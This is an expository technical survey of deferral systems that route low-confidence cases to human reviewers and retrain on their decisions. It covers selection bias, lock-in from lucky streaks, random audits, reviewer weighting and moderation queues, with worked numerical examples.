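# Training automated systems on the human decisions they fall back on

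## How a reviewer's decision becomes a training label

Many organisations use machine-learning systems that decide the cases they score as easy and pass the rest to a person. A clinic may accept a model's diagnosis when the model's confidence is high and send the other patients to a specialist. An online forum may remove obvious spam automatically and leave borderline posts to a moderator. To *defer* a case is to pass it to a person. The person who decides it is the *reviewer*, and the result is a *fallback decision*.

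A fallback decision settles a real case, such as what diagnosis a patient gets or whether a post stays up. Often the operator also stores the decision as the correct answer for that case, and developers train the next version of the system on it. A decision used this way is a *fallback label*. The new version then defers a new set of cases, reviewers decide them, and developers train the following version on those decisions. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs affect the data that later versions learn from.

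The system's confidence determines which of its answers a person checks, and therefore which of its mistakes anyone can correct.

### One turn of the cycle

Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications. For each application, the model produces an answer and a confidence score, a number meant to track how likely the answer is to be right. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the ways of getting such a score. Many classifiers already output a value for each possible answer, so the developer can read the confidence off those values. The developer can also train several models and measure how much they disagree, or alter the input slightly (rotate an image, for instance) and see whether the answer changes. All of these are proxies that describe how the model behaves on a case, which the developer hopes is related to whether the answer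 is right.

The system then compares the score with a confidence threshold and defers if the score falls below it. Raising the threshold makes the automated decisions more accurate but leaves fewer of them. Most systems use one threshold for all cases. Hendrickx and colleagues describe this as a strict assumption because it requires the score to be equally trustworthy for every type of case. Separate thresholds for different types avoid that assumption but take more data to set. A developer can also fix the workload instead of the threshold, for example by ranking the cases by confidence and deferring the bottom 20%.

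Above the threshold, the system makes an *automated decision*, and no person reviews the case. Some of these decisions will be wrong, and these are called *confident errors*. A decent confidence score may not catch most of them. A model can be unreliable because a case is ambiguous or because it is unlike anything in the training data. The most common classifiers learn only where the boundary between the answers lies, so they have no direct information about which cases are familiar. Their scores can flag an ambiguous case near the boundary, but a case of an entirely new type may land far from it and get a high confidence score. Catching that case takes a separate novelty detector, or a model that also learns what the training data look like.

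A reviewer decides the cases that score below the threshold. The reviewer may see the model's suggestion and its score, or only the case file. The reviewer may also have information that the model doesn't receive. The operator logs the decision.

The next step is to clean the data, which means deciding how to handle duplicates, reviewers who contradict each other, and reviewers who are not very good. *Some people aren't worth listening to* (2020) builds this step into training. A classifier labels a batch of cases, a pool of agents responds to each label with another label, and the training scheme estimates whether each response is worth using before it adjusts the classifier. In the experiments, the agents receive the true answers but the classifier never does, so the experimenters can check afterwards how well the filtering worked. An operator of a live system doesn't have the true answers,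 so they have to judge reviewers by how often they agree with one another or with the model.

Developers then retrain the system on data that includes the fallback labels. *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (Andersen and Maalej, 2023) describes a pattern called continuous learning, in which developers retrain on a regular schedule, perhaps daily, or whenever enough new labels from live use have accumulated. Developers can leave out the cases the system decided automatically, or give them *assumed labels*, taken from the system's own decision or from the fact that nobody objected to it.

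The second option is currently in use. *General Hazard Detection* (2026) describes a procedure for training a model to judge compliance with safety rules. The model predicts labels with a confidence for each. People annotate the samples where it is uncertain or where predictions disagree, and the remaining samples get the model's own labels. The model then retrains on the result, and the cycle repeats until the annotation budget runs out. This happens during development, before any real case depends on the answer, but the data flow in the same way.

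Finally, the operator deploys the new model, often with a new threshold. The old threshold may not work even if the operator wants to keep the same policy, because a score of 0.9 from the new model may not mean the same thing as 0.9 from the old one.

### Why developers reuse these decisions

The obvious reason to train on fallback decisions is to save money. Expert labels are expensive, and the organisation has already paid for these because somebody had to decide the cases anyway. The labels are also current, because they come from recent cases. Andersen and Maalej point out that slang, laws and even image resolutions change, and that a model struggles with patterns missing from its training data. *Becoming Good at AI for Good* (2021), which deals with machine-learning projects for social causes, treats labels and feedback from people after deployment as a common way to improve a model,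 and counts it as a drawback of one-off projects that they mostly miss out on this.

Sometimes reviewers' decisions are the only training data available. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, give the example of a company that wants to automate part of its hiring, but the task is so specific to the company that no suitable training set exists. The employees who will decide the deferred applications therefore also label the first applicants, and the company gradually shifts the work to the classifier as it learns. A system whose reviewers are its only source of training labels is called a *closed deferral pipeline*.

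The remaining reason is that some fallback labels should teach the model more than another easy case would, because they come from where it is weak. But Hendrickx and colleagues also describe regions where more data does not help, because the recorded features do not determine the answer. If an honest claim and a fraudulent one look identical on the form, more labels will not help the model tell them apart. A confidence threshold will keep sending such cases to reviewers, and they will always need a person unless the form is improved.

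### The reject option and active learning

Two older lines of research feed into this practice, and neither of them had quite this problem in view.

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer goes back to the machine reading of printed text. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated the recognition of characters blurred by worn print and electrical noise as a decision under risk. Each outcome, including rejection, has an assigned loss, and the best system minimises the expected loss. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the optimum rule for rejecting and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

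Let *p* be the probability that the model's best answer is right, *E* the cost of a wrong decision and *R* the cost of a review, and let a correct decision cost nothing. Automating the case then costs (1 − *p*) × *E* on average, and deferring it costs *R*, so automating is cheaper whenever *p* is greater than 1 − *R*/*E*. If a mistake costs £1,000 and a review costs £50, the threshold should be 0.95. With only two possible answers, a review that costs more than half as much as a mistake is never worth buying, because a random guess would be wrong only half the time.

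All of this requires *p* to be the true probability. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the scores are estimated from data, which in practice they always are. A system that gives a score of 0.97 to cases it gets right 60% of the time will automate every one of them, and the calculation will appear to justify it. Chow's setting also assumes the probabilities are known at the outset, so the machine has nothing to learn. A rejected character goes to a person and has no effect on how the machine reads the next one.

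Active learning is a training method in which the algorithm picks the examples that people should label. In the usual version, as Andersen and Maalej describe it, the algorithm ranks a large pool of unlabelled examples by how much each would contribute to training, a person labels the top few, and the model retrains. This repeats until the budget is gone or the model is accurate enough. The algorithm often ranks examples by the model's uncertainty, which makes active learning look a lot like deferral.

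In active learning, people are asked for labels only to train the model, whereas a fallback decision has to settle someone's case. Nobody is waiting for the answer to an active learning query, and the developer can discard a bad label without affecting anyone outside the project. A reviewer handling a fallback case can't skip it for being uninformative. The system chose it because a mistake looked likely, whether or not the label would improve the model. Hendrickx and colleagues give the example of outliers, which are of little use in active learning because their labels do not improve the model, but which a system that defers needs to find because it is likely to get them wrong. In the same survey, they suggest combining the two fields by requesting labels for the rejected cases, which is roughly what a deferral pipeline with retraining does.

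*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies a system that receives cases one at a time, either answers or abstains on each, and learns the correct answer if and only if it abstains. The running example is a smart speaker that can classify a request itself or send it to a larger model on a server. Abstaining prevents a possible mistake and is also the only way to get a label. The paper contrasts this with earlier work by Cortes and colleagues, in which the system gets feedback only on the cases it answers, as when it hands a hard case to a user who never reports the outcome. Learning the correct answer for only some cases is called *selective feedback*, and in a deferral pipeline those are the deferred cases.

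### An invented insurer

In this invented example, an insurer's system receives 10,000 claims a day, decides 8,000 automatically and defers 2,000 to human reviewers. The system gets 240 of its decisions wrong, and 200 of those errors fall among 500 claims of a new type, perhaps for damage to a kind of home battery that barely existed when the developers assembled the training data. The reviewers get 160 of their 2,000 claims wrong.

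| Claims | Number | Wrong decisions | Error rate | Labels for retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, familiar types | 7,500 | 40 | 0.5% | none |
| Automated, new type | 500 | 200 | 40% | none |
| Deferred to reviewers | 2,000 | 160 | 8% | 2,000 |

The new training set contains the 160 wrong labels and none of the 240 confident errors. The reviewers' 8% error rate may be respectable, since they handle the hard claims. But the system performs worst, by a wide margin, on the battery claims, and none of those claims are in the data meant to improve it.

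### Selection, influence and routing

The loop can go wrong in three separate ways in this example, and a fix for one may not help with the others.

*Selection* concerns which cases get labels. Automated battery claims get none, however long the system runs. If nothing else changes, ten days of operation produce 20,000 fallback labels, 1,600 of them wrong, and none are for these claims. The insurer could fill the gap with assumed labels and train on all 10,000 claims a day. This would lower the share of wrong labels from 8% to 4%, and it would probably help with the familiar claims, where only 40 labels in 7,500 would be wrong. But the training set would also present 200 wrong decisions on battery claims as correct, and the next model would learn to repeat them. An average over the whole training set would hide this problem. To find it, someone has to check claims that the system was confident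 about, which can be done through a *random audit*, the human review of cases drawn by chance.

*Influence* is the effect of the system's output on the labels that reviewers do make. If the review screen shows a suggested decision, it may pull the reviewer towards that decision, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Andersen and Maalej list blind trust in false evidence among the risks of giving people machine recommendations, and a later section covers the experiments. In the insurer's case, some of the 160 wrong labels may be the reviewers' own mistakes, and others may be wrong suggestions from the model that a reviewer accepted. Labels of the second kind train the model on its own errors as if they were human judgement, and the insurer can't tell the two kinds apart unless the log also records what was on the screen.

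A classifier can influence its own training labels even without swaying the human reviewers. Keswani and colleagues treat the classifier as one more expert alongside the human ones. When the pipeline consults all of them and takes the weighted majority as the answer, the classifier's prediction counts toward the label it will be trained on.

Retraining also affects *routing*, meaning which claims the system defers next. Suppose the 2,000 fallback labels make the new model much more confident about water damage. Claims that used to go to a reviewer now clear the threshold, and the system automates them. The insurer wanted this, and it has no downside if the labels were good. But if many of the 160 mistakes were about water damage, the model may learn them and repeat them with enough confidence to clear the threshold, so no reviewer will see them.

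How far this goes depends on the threshold rule. With a fixed threshold, a more confident model defers fewer claims, so reviewers produce fewer labels. If the system instead defers a fixed 20% of claims, reviewers still get 2,000, but other low-scoring claims replace the water damage claims. Hendrickx and colleagues also describe thresholds that adjust as cases arrive, automating more after a correct prediction and less after a wrong one. This works if the outcome of every prediction becomes known. Under selective feedback, the outcomes of automated decisions are missing, and if the system counts a missing outcome as a correct prediction, it will keep automating more cases.

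Retraining can also change who gets a deferred case. In the pipeline that Keswani and colleagues study, a component called the deferrer learns how much weight to give each expert on each kind of case. It raises the weight of experts who matched the correct answer and lowers the weight of those who did not. When the correct answer is unknown, the pipeline can use its own combined decision instead, and then an expert who correctly disagrees with the majority loses weight.

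Keswani and colleagues work through a simple case with two groups of applicants. Every expert is always right about one group and no better than a coin toss about the other, and most of the experts are biased against the same group. If 80% of them are, and each application goes to one expert at random, accuracy starts at 90% for the favoured group and 60% for the other. Keswani and colleagues prove that repeated training on the pipeline's own combined answers does not shrink that gap. They therefore use information from outside the loop. Before training starts, they match experts to the applicants they are likely to judge well, based on what is already known about each expert's background.

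## What theory says about learning only from deferred cases

Learning only from deferred cases can cause problems even when every label is correct. Real reviewers make mistakes, and a retrained system may inherit them. To rule out this source of error, most of the theory assumes that reviewers are never wrong, so any damage must come from which cases they see.

### What ends up in the training set

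Let *x* be everything the system has on record about a case and *y* the correct answer. An insurer would like a model of P(*y* | *x*), the probability of each answer given the record, that works for all its claims. What it has is labels for the deferred claims, which follow the distribution P(*x*, *y* | deferred). That distribution splits into two factors:

P(*x*, *y* | deferred) = P(*x* | deferred) × P(*y* | *x*, deferred)

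Deferral always distorts the mix of cases, P(*x* | deferred), because it sends reviewers the hard ones. The relation between records and correct answers, P(*y* | *x*, deferred), stays the same as long as deferral depends only on the record *x*. A confidence score meets this condition because the system computes it from the record. Two claims with identical records get the same score, so the system defers both or automates both.

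The condition fails when someone uses information outside the records to decide which cases get reviewed. Suppose customers can phone and demand a human review, and honest customers do this more often than fraudsters. Fraud will then be less common among reviewed claims than among unreviewed claims with the same records, and a model trained on the reviewed claims will underestimate fraud.

The effect of the distorted mix depends on the model. Suppose there are 9,000 storm claims, of which 2% are fraudulent, and 1,000 theft claims, of which 40% are. The system defers every theft claim and a random tenth of the storm claims, so reviewers get 1,900 claims and find 418 frauds. A model that estimates a separate rate for each type correctly gets 2% and 40%. If the model is too simple to separate the types, it estimates an overall rate of 22% (418 out of 1,900), when the true rate is 5.8%.

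Given enough labels, training only on deferred cases does no harm if deferral depends only on each case's record, if the system defers every kind of case at least some of the time, and if the model can represent the true relation between records and labels.

The standard fix for the simple model's problem is to weight each label by one over the probability that the system would defer that claim. Each reviewed storm claim then counts ten times, which gives 580 frauds in 10,000 claims, the correct rate of 5.8%.

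Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) derived weights for active learning from a fixed pool in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*. The algorithm never draws the same case twice, so the selection probabilities change with every draw, and simply dividing by them gives a biased estimate. Their preferred estimator, LURE, corrects this bias. When only a small share of the pool gets labels, an early case drawn with ten times the uniform probability gets a weight of about 0.1, and one drawn with a tenth of the uniform probability gets a weight of about 10. If the algorithm draws uniformly, every weight is 1.

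Correcting the bias with weights is worthwhile in linear regression, where it gave better estimates from less data. Every point affects the whole line, so a large number of odd cases distorts the fit everywhere. For neural networks, Farquhar and colleagues found that the correction can be useless or even harmful during training. These models have so many parameters that a training case mostly affects predictions for similar cases, and the bias can even help by discouraging overfitting. An insurer with a large neural network therefore has little reason to worry about the distorted mix itself, but it should worry about cases that are missing from the mix altogether.

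### Why reweighting fails when the chance of review is zero

The reweighting worked for storm claims because the system deferred some of them at random. With an ordinary confidence threshold, every case below the threshold goes to a reviewer with probability 1, and every case above it with probability 0. All the deferred cases then get a weight of 1, so reweighting changes nothing, and the cases above the threshold have no labels to reweight.

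Farquhar and colleagues give the exact size of the resulting error. Let *r* be the true average loss over all cases (if the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, *r* is just the error rate). If the selection rule gives some cases no chance of a label, the corrected estimate comes out on average at

*r* − (total loss on the never-selected cases) / (number of all cases)

Cases that are never selected drop out of the sum, as though the model had made no mistakes on them. For the insurer in the earlier example, with 240 confident errors in 10,000 claims, the estimated error rate would be 2.4 percentage points too low. On average, the estimate is never too high.

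The proposed fix is to pick a case uniformly at random with some small probability and follow the usual rule otherwise. In a deferral system, this amounts to a random audit.

In statistics, *positivity* is the requirement that every case has some chance of getting a label. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain why this requirement often fails even when people choose which cases get labels. *Selective labels* arise when a person's decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that defendant would have reoffended on release, so the data only include outcomes for people who were released. In New Hampshire, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. If judges never release such defendants, a model has no outcomes for them and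 must extrapolate from other defendants to make predictions about them.

Under the proposed remedy, the developer takes the experts' decision as the correct label where experts almost always decide the same way, and uses ordinary reweighting for everything else. De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this on data from the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and the model predicts whether the child will be placed outside the home within 730 days.

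On the real data, the extra labels made no difference to overall performance, probably because workers were nearly certain to dismiss only a few calls. The researchers then altered the data so that workers dismissed far more calls and were always right to do so. A model trained only on the investigated calls now did poorly on the dismissed ones, and testing it on investigated calls did not reveal this. A deferral system can likewise have good accuracy on the reviewed cases and very poor accuracy on the rest.

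The remedy transfers badly because it assumes that knowledgeable people who all agree are probably right. Above a confidence threshold, the machine makes the decisions, and it can be perfectly consistent about a kind of case for which it has never seen a correct answer. Copying its consistent decisions into the training set therefore means using assumed labels.

### How a lucky streak becomes permanent

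A fixed threshold leaves the same region unlabelled from the start. When incoming labels determine what a system automates, new unlabelled regions can also form by accident.

Suppose a system sorts its answers into confidence levels and automates a level once its measured accuracy reaches 90%. One level is truly 80% accurate, so reviewers should keep deciding those cases. There is still about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that the machine is correct in all of the first ten cases reviewed at that level. If so, its measured accuracy is 100%, and the system automates the level. Reviewers then stop labeling those cases, which leads to *lock-in*: the estimate stays at 100% forever, while one in five of the automated decisions is wrong.

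The 11% figure understates the chance of reaching the 90% bar, because nine correct out of ten is also enough. Including that case raises the chance to about 38%. Real systems also have more than one level. With twenty independent levels like this one, at least one would start with a perfect run of ten about 90% of the time.

If a level is truly 95% accurate but happens to start with three mistakes in ten cases, the system keeps deferring, more labels arrive, and the average recovers. Estimates that are too high don't get corrected this way, because the system stops deferring and receives no more labels.

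*To Defer or Not to Defer* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) proposes an algorithm, KL-PBD, that guards against this. A language model answers a stream of questions, and its confidence level is the number of times it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. The system either returns the answer or queues the question for experts, who are always right but take time. The language model never changes, so the system only has to learn how accurate the model is at each confidence level. KL-PBD replaces the raw average with a lower confidence bound, which is the lowest true accuracy still reasonably compatible with the reviews so far.

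The exact definition goes like this. If *n* reviews at a level found a share *h* of the answers correct, the bound is the smallest *q* (no larger than *h*) for which

*n* × kl(*h*, *q*) ≤ ln *T* + ln ln *T*

Here *T* is the number of rounds the system runs, and kl is the relative entropy, which measures how poorly a true accuracy of *q* fits an observed share of *h*. When every review found the machine correct, kl(1, *q*) is ln(1/*q*). For *T* = 10,000, the right-hand side is 11.43. Ignoring queues, raising the bound to 0.9 takes 11.43 / ln(1/0.9) reviews, which rounds up to 109 correct reviews in a row. A level with a true accuracy of 80% has about a 3 in 100 billion chance of producing such a run.

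This caution delays automation. If a level is truly 95% accurate and its reviews show exactly 95%, the bound reaches 90% only after about 680 reviews. Until then, experts review answers that the system should have been automating.

Saketos and colleagues measure *regret*, the expected extra cost compared with the best policy that knew every level's accuracy from the start. Let *K* be the number of levels. If every level's accuracy is at least γ away from the point where deferring and automating cost the same, regret grows no faster than *K* log *T* / γ. Without that condition, it grows roughly like √(*KT*), because some levels may be so close to that point that it takes a long time to learn which option is better. They also prove matching lower bounds, so another algorithm could not improve much on these rates.

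Increasing the number of questions from 10,000 to 100,000 raises log *T* by a quarter but makes the loss from a locked-in level ten times larger.

This happened in experiments with a greedy version of the algorithm, which had the same decision rule but used the raw average in place of the lower bound. The experiments covered nine combinations of three small Qwen language models and three question sets (maths word problems, harder maths and medical exam questions), with 100 runs of 100,000 questions each. A wrong answer carried a penalty of 1 and a review a penalty of 0.25, plus a small penalty for waiting.

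In all nine combinations, the greedy runs that deferred less had higher regret, with correlations between −0.95 and −0.85. Lock-in should produce this pattern, because an early lucky streak both cuts off the reviews and lets the mistakes through. In one combination, the regret of individual greedy runs ranged from 11 to 10,658 purely by luck. Average regret in that combination was 1,141 for the greedy version, 299 for KL-PBD and 115 for KL-PBD+, a variant with a less cautious bound. KL-PBD+ showed neither the spread nor the correlation.

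The greedy version can do better on short runs. With one model on the harder maths questions, its average regret was 108 after 10,000 questions, against 130 for KL-PBD. After 200,000 questions, it was 2,114, against 545 for KL-PBD. An operator with a small caseload could reasonably decide that KL-PBD's caution isn't worthwhile.

Trusting the model's own confidence is also risky. On the medical questions, the largest of the three models was right only 79% of the time when it gave the same answer all 20 times.

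None of this protects against changes in accuracy, because KL-PBD assumes that accuracy at each level stays the same for the whole run. If a level's true accuracy is 95% when the system automates it and later drops to 70% because the incoming cases change, the estimate stays too high because there are no new labels to correct it. Retraining the model causes the same problem, because the 109 old reviews were of a model that is no longer in use. The drop would be detected only if people kept reviewing some of the automated cases.

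### What random deferral costs

The obvious way to keep getting labels is to defer some cases at random. Gangrade and colleagues calculate the loss from doing this under selective feedback. Their system starts with *N* candidate rules, each of which answers some cases and defers others. The benchmark is the rule that, in hindsight, defers the fewest cases while making no mistakes. There is always a rule that makes no mistakes, because the list includes one that defers everything.

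Their basic algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep a list of the rules that have not yet made an observed mistake.
2. If all the rules on the list agree about a case, follow them.
3. If they disagree, toss a biased coin. With probability *p*, defer the case. Otherwise, give any answer that one of the rules proposes.
4. After a random deferral, strike off every rule that would have answered wrongly.

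Each time a bad rule would make a mistake on a disputed case, the system has probability *p* of deferring the case and striking the rule off. A bad rule therefore makes about 1/*p* mistakes on average before the system removes it. With *N* rules, and a logarithmic factor to allow for bad luck, the system makes at most 9*N* log(2*N*/δ) / *p* mistakes with probability at least 1 − δ, so the bound grows like *N* log *N* / *p*. The coin tosses add at most about *pT* deferrals over *T* cases.

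Halving *p* therefore halves the extra reviews but doubles the bound on mistakes. Setting *p* to √(*N*/*T*) makes both grow like √(*NT*), ignoring logarithms.

For large *T*, even a smarter rule can't keep both mistakes and extra deferrals low. This follows from comparing two hypothetical worlds that contain only one kind of case, with one tempting answer. In the safe world the answer is always right, so every deferral is unnecessary. In the risky world it is wrong with some small probability γ, and the system should always defer. The system can't tell the two worlds apart until a deferral reveals a wrong answer. Until then, a system that rarely defers in the safe world will also rarely defer in the risky one.

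If the system makes *K* wasted deferrals on average in the safe world, a γ of 1/*K* is small enough for it to miss quite easily. The theorem then gives at least *T*/(*e*²*K*) − 1 mistakes on average in the risky world. Over a million cases, a system that averages 1,000 wasted deferrals in the safe world averages at least 134 mistakes in the risky one, and a system that averages 100 wasted deferrals averages at least 1,352 mistakes. How the best possible trade-off depends on the number of candidate rules remains an open question.

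This is consistent with KL-PBD's logarithmic regret bound, which applies when every accuracy stays a fixed distance from the threshold. Here, the risky world gets harder to detect as the caseload grows. In the worst case, KL-PBD's regret also grows like √*T*.

Operators shouldn't copy the basic algorithm's practice of never tossing the coin when the remaining rules agree. This is safe in the theory because the benchmark rule never answers wrongly and always stays on the list, so a unanimous answer must be right. But nobody deploying a real system would want to rely on a rule that defers every case just to ensure that the list contains one that never answers wrongly.

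In experiments on image recognition and gas sensor data, Gangrade and colleagues used 600 candidate rules, all of which made mistakes. They relaxed the algorithm to drop only the rules with too many observed mistakes, and used a variant that tosses the coin on every case. When cases come from a fixed distribution, this variant also replaces the factor of *N* in the mistake bound with logarithms. The variant is the better model for practice because confident errors are likely to occur in cases where all the candidate rules agree.

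### When the system can deduce the answer

Random deferral inevitably sends reviewers some cases whose answers were never in doubt. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Proutiere and colleagues, 2026) studies when a system can safely skip those reviews. The system receives each question as an embedding, a list of numbers that places the text at a point in space. The key assumption is that questions with the same correct answer fill a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

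If an expert has given the same answer to several questions, every question inside their convex hull (the shape a rubber band would make around them) must have that answer too. The Conservative Hull-based Classifier (CHC) answers only questions inside these hulls and asks the expert about the rest. Under the assumptions, it never makes a mistake, and it doesn't need to make random choices.

In one dimension, this takes very few expert calls. The average is at most 2*N* ln(*T* + 1), where *N* is now the number of possible answers. With two answers and 10,000 questions, the bound is about 37 calls.

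The bound grows like (log *T*)^*d* in *d* dimensions, and the hulls cover a negligible part of the space until the number of labels is exponential in *d*. The embeddings in the experiments had between 784 and 4,096 dimensions. So Réveillard and colleagues also propose a looser version, which gives up the guarantee of zero mistakes and answers when a question is sufficiently closer to one hull than to any other. It had the lowest regret of the methods they compared on a set of Quora questions. But it has no proven regret bound, and the comparison used the best-performing setting for each tunable method.

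CHC also depends on questions arriving from a fixed distribution. An adversary could place each new question in the gap between two hulls, forcing the system either to ask nearly every time or to keep making mistakes. If the correct answers changed, CHC would keep giving the old ones inside its hulls without asking again.

A system can therefore sometimes still learn when some cases have no chance of review. CHC can do this because the convexity assumption lets it infer the missing answers. A confidence threshold alone provides no such assumption.

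### When there are too few reviewers

In the settings discussed so far, an operator who wants a label can pay for one, even if the expert takes a while to provide it. On a large platform, though, reviewing one post may mean leaving another unreviewed. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, which works out to four million posts per reviewer.

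In the model, each post has a type that the system can observe and a level of harm that only a human can see. The system decides whether to keep or remove the post, whether to send it for review, and which waiting post the reviewers should handle next. A wrong decision does damage for as long as the post would attract views, so mistakes about long-lived posts matter more. The system gets a label only when a post reaches the front of the queue.

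Suppose first that the distribution of harm within each type of post is known. The system will still make mistakes on individual posts, so it needs human reviewers. Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post for review when the expected damage from leaving it to the machine, multiplied by a constant, is at least the number of posts of the same type already waiting. A fixed threshold ignores this queue, so it can overload reviewers in busy hours and leave them idle in quiet ones.

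When the system has to learn how harmful each type is, a common approach is optimism, which means assuming that a review of an unfamiliar type is as valuable as the data plausibly allow. The system then sends unfamiliar types for review, and its estimates stabilize. KL-PBD's pessimism about the machine has much the same effect, because assuming the machine is less reliable raises the estimated value of a review.

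When reviewers are scarce, optimism can fail completely. In the counterexample from Lykouris and Weng, a platform has text posts, half of them harmful, and videos, 95% of them harmful. The system already has enough data on the text posts but none on the videos. Videos stay relevant for only 1/96 as long as text posts, so reviewing any one video could prevent little harm, even on the most optimistic estimate. The text queue is also always longer, and the scheduling rule favours long queues. The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2/*T*, reviewers never see a video. Without data, the system estimates the average harm of a video at zero and keeps them all up.

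The optimistic estimate counts only the damage that a review would prevent from the post being reviewed, and leaves out the label's value for every later video. Reviewing a single video is hardly worth the reviewer's time, but from a handful of reviews the system would learn to take down nearly all the videos it now leaves up.

The solution is a separate queue that holds one post at a time, for posts that are worth labelling. A post enters if the queue is empty and the system can't yet tell whether posts of that type are harmful on average. Reviewers handle it before anything else. Once the system has enough labels to tell, posts of that type no longer enter the queue.

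The number of posts that pass through this queue grows only with the logarithm of the running time, so the queue takes up a shrinking share of the reviewers' work. Lykouris and Weng prove that the average regret per period approaches a level proportional to the square root of the longest post lifetime, if the number of types is small. They also show that, in some settings, no deterministic policy can improve on that dependence on lifetime, even if it is given the average harm of every type in advance. In the long run, learning from scarce and delayed labels therefore adds very little to the average regret.

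In this model, the arrival rates and the number of reviewers can vary over time, but the harm distribution of each type of post can't. If a mostly harmless type became harmful after the system had decided how to treat it, the separate queue alone would not make the system reconsider.

### What perfect reviewers hide

These methods assume the reviewer's answer is correct, and some are efficient because they never check it again. In the basic algorithm from Gangrade and colleagues, one wrong label can permanently eliminate the best rule. In CHC, one wrong label can extend a hull across a boundary, and the system will then give wrong answers inside the hull without deferring to the reviewer.

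The assumption also makes deferral look better than it is. If the machine is 80% accurate on some kind of case and the reviewers are 75% accurate, sending those cases to reviewers increases the number of mistakes, and training on their decisions may teach the model to make more mistakes too.

KL-PBD has a subtler weakness when reviewers are fallible, because its counts measure how often the reviewer agrees with the machine, not how often the machine is right. In the earlier example of a level with a true accuracy of 80%, if reviewers approve all of the machine's correct answers and three quarters of its wrong ones, the recorded accuracy will settle at around 95%. After about 680 reviews, the lower confidence bound passes 90% and the system automates the level, even though one answer in five is wrong. Requiring more reviews before automating wouldn't help, because the bound is converging on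 95%.

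## What simulations show about retraining on faulty or influenced labels

Most of the theory assumes perfect reviewers. Researchers mostly study imperfect ones by simulation, because they can then compare every label with the correct answer, which the operator of a live system usually can't do. The simulated reviewers are simple rules, such as "give the right answer 80% of the time", and the results depend heavily on which rules the researchers chose.

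### Rewarding reviewers who agree

In the closed deferral pipeline that Keswani and colleagues study, each reviewer's weight sets their chance of being consulted or how much their vote counts. When nobody knows the correct answer to a case, the pipeline treats its own combined answer as correct. It then trains the classifier on that answer, raises the weights of reviewers who gave it, and lowers the weights of the others.

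In the earlier example, each reviewer is always right about one group of applicants and right half the time about the other. If 75% of reviewers are biased against the same group, instead of 80%, and each application goes to one reviewer at random, accuracy starts at 87.5% for the favoured group and 62.5% for the other.

Training doesn't shrink this gap because when one reviewer decides a case alone, the combined answer is that reviewer's answer. The reviewer therefore always agrees with it and gains weight, even when wrong. For an applicant from the disfavoured group, the pipeline picks an accurate reviewer a quarter of the time, which raises its accuracy for that group. The rest of the time it picks one who decides by coin toss, which lowers that accuracy by a third as much. These changes average out to zero, so the expected gap stays at 25 points.

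This is an average over many possible runs. In a single run, a reviewer who gains weight early gets more cases, and so gains more weight. The pipeline can drift towards the accurate reviewers or away from them, depending on who happened to get the first cases.

The proof also depends on each case going to only one reviewer. Suppose 40 reviewers, 30 of them biased, vote on every case with equal weight. If the biased reviewers toss their coins independently, the majority is right about 95% of the time for the disfavoured group, because the ten accurate reviewers vote the same way and the others' errors mostly cancel. The accurate reviewers then match the combined answer more often than the rest and gain weight, as the pipeline's designer intended.

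But people with the same bias often make the same mistakes. If the 30 biased reviewers all get the same cases wrong, the majority is right only half the time for the disfavoured group and always right for the other. The accuracy gap between the groups doubles to 50 percentage points, and each time the accurate reviewers correctly disagree with the majority, their judgments count for less.

### Matching reviewers to cases

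To match reviewers to cases before training starts, the operator scores each reviewer on each category of case and sets the starting weights in proportion to these scores. A company could score employees by whether their field matches the applicant's. A platform could ask moderators which dialects they write in, or label a few posts by hand and check which moderators get them right. Training then continues as before. A second version blends the scores with the learned weights and phases the scores out.

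The scores don't have to be perfect. If the operator in the example with 75% biased reviewers gives unsuitable reviewers a tenth of the weight of suitable ones, starting accuracy is about 98.4% for the favoured group and 88.5% for the other, so the gap falls from 25 points to about 10. Training can also identify accurate reviewers whom the scores underrated, but the proof requires that accurate reviewers already hold more than half the total weight for that category and that the underrated reviewer's own weight isn't too small.

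The first test used artificial data points in two clusters, orange and blue. The classifier's inputs were sufficient to determine the answers for orange points but useless for blue ones. One simulated reviewer was always right about orange points and right 20% of the time about blue ones, and the reverse was true of the other. Starting scores of 0.6 for the better reviewer and 0.4 for the worse one were enough for a run to reach 92% accuracy. With equal scores, accuracy was 60%, the same as picking one of the two reviewers at random. The version that phases out the scores reached about 75% at best.

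This setting favours the method because every point has a reviewer who is always right about it, and the scores indicate who that reviewer is.

In the second test, the pipeline had to classify 25,000 tweets as offensive or not. Of the 40 simulated reviewers, 30 were mainly familiar with standard English and ten with African-American English (AAE). Each was 30 percentage points less accurate on the other dialect. A committee of five decided each tweet by majority vote. The scores identified only two suitable reviewers per dialect for the matching methods.

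| Method | Overall accuracy | AAE posts | Standard English posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random committee, as reported | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Matched starting weights, as reported | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Matched weights, phased out, as reported | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Random committee, calculated from the stated design | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.88 |

The reported figures for the two dialects look wrong. Three quarters of the reviewers are worse at AAE posts, so a random committee should do worse on those posts, but the reported accuracy is much higher for them. The figures implied by the stated reviewer accuracies, shown in the last row of the table, are almost the same as the reported ones with the dialects swapped.

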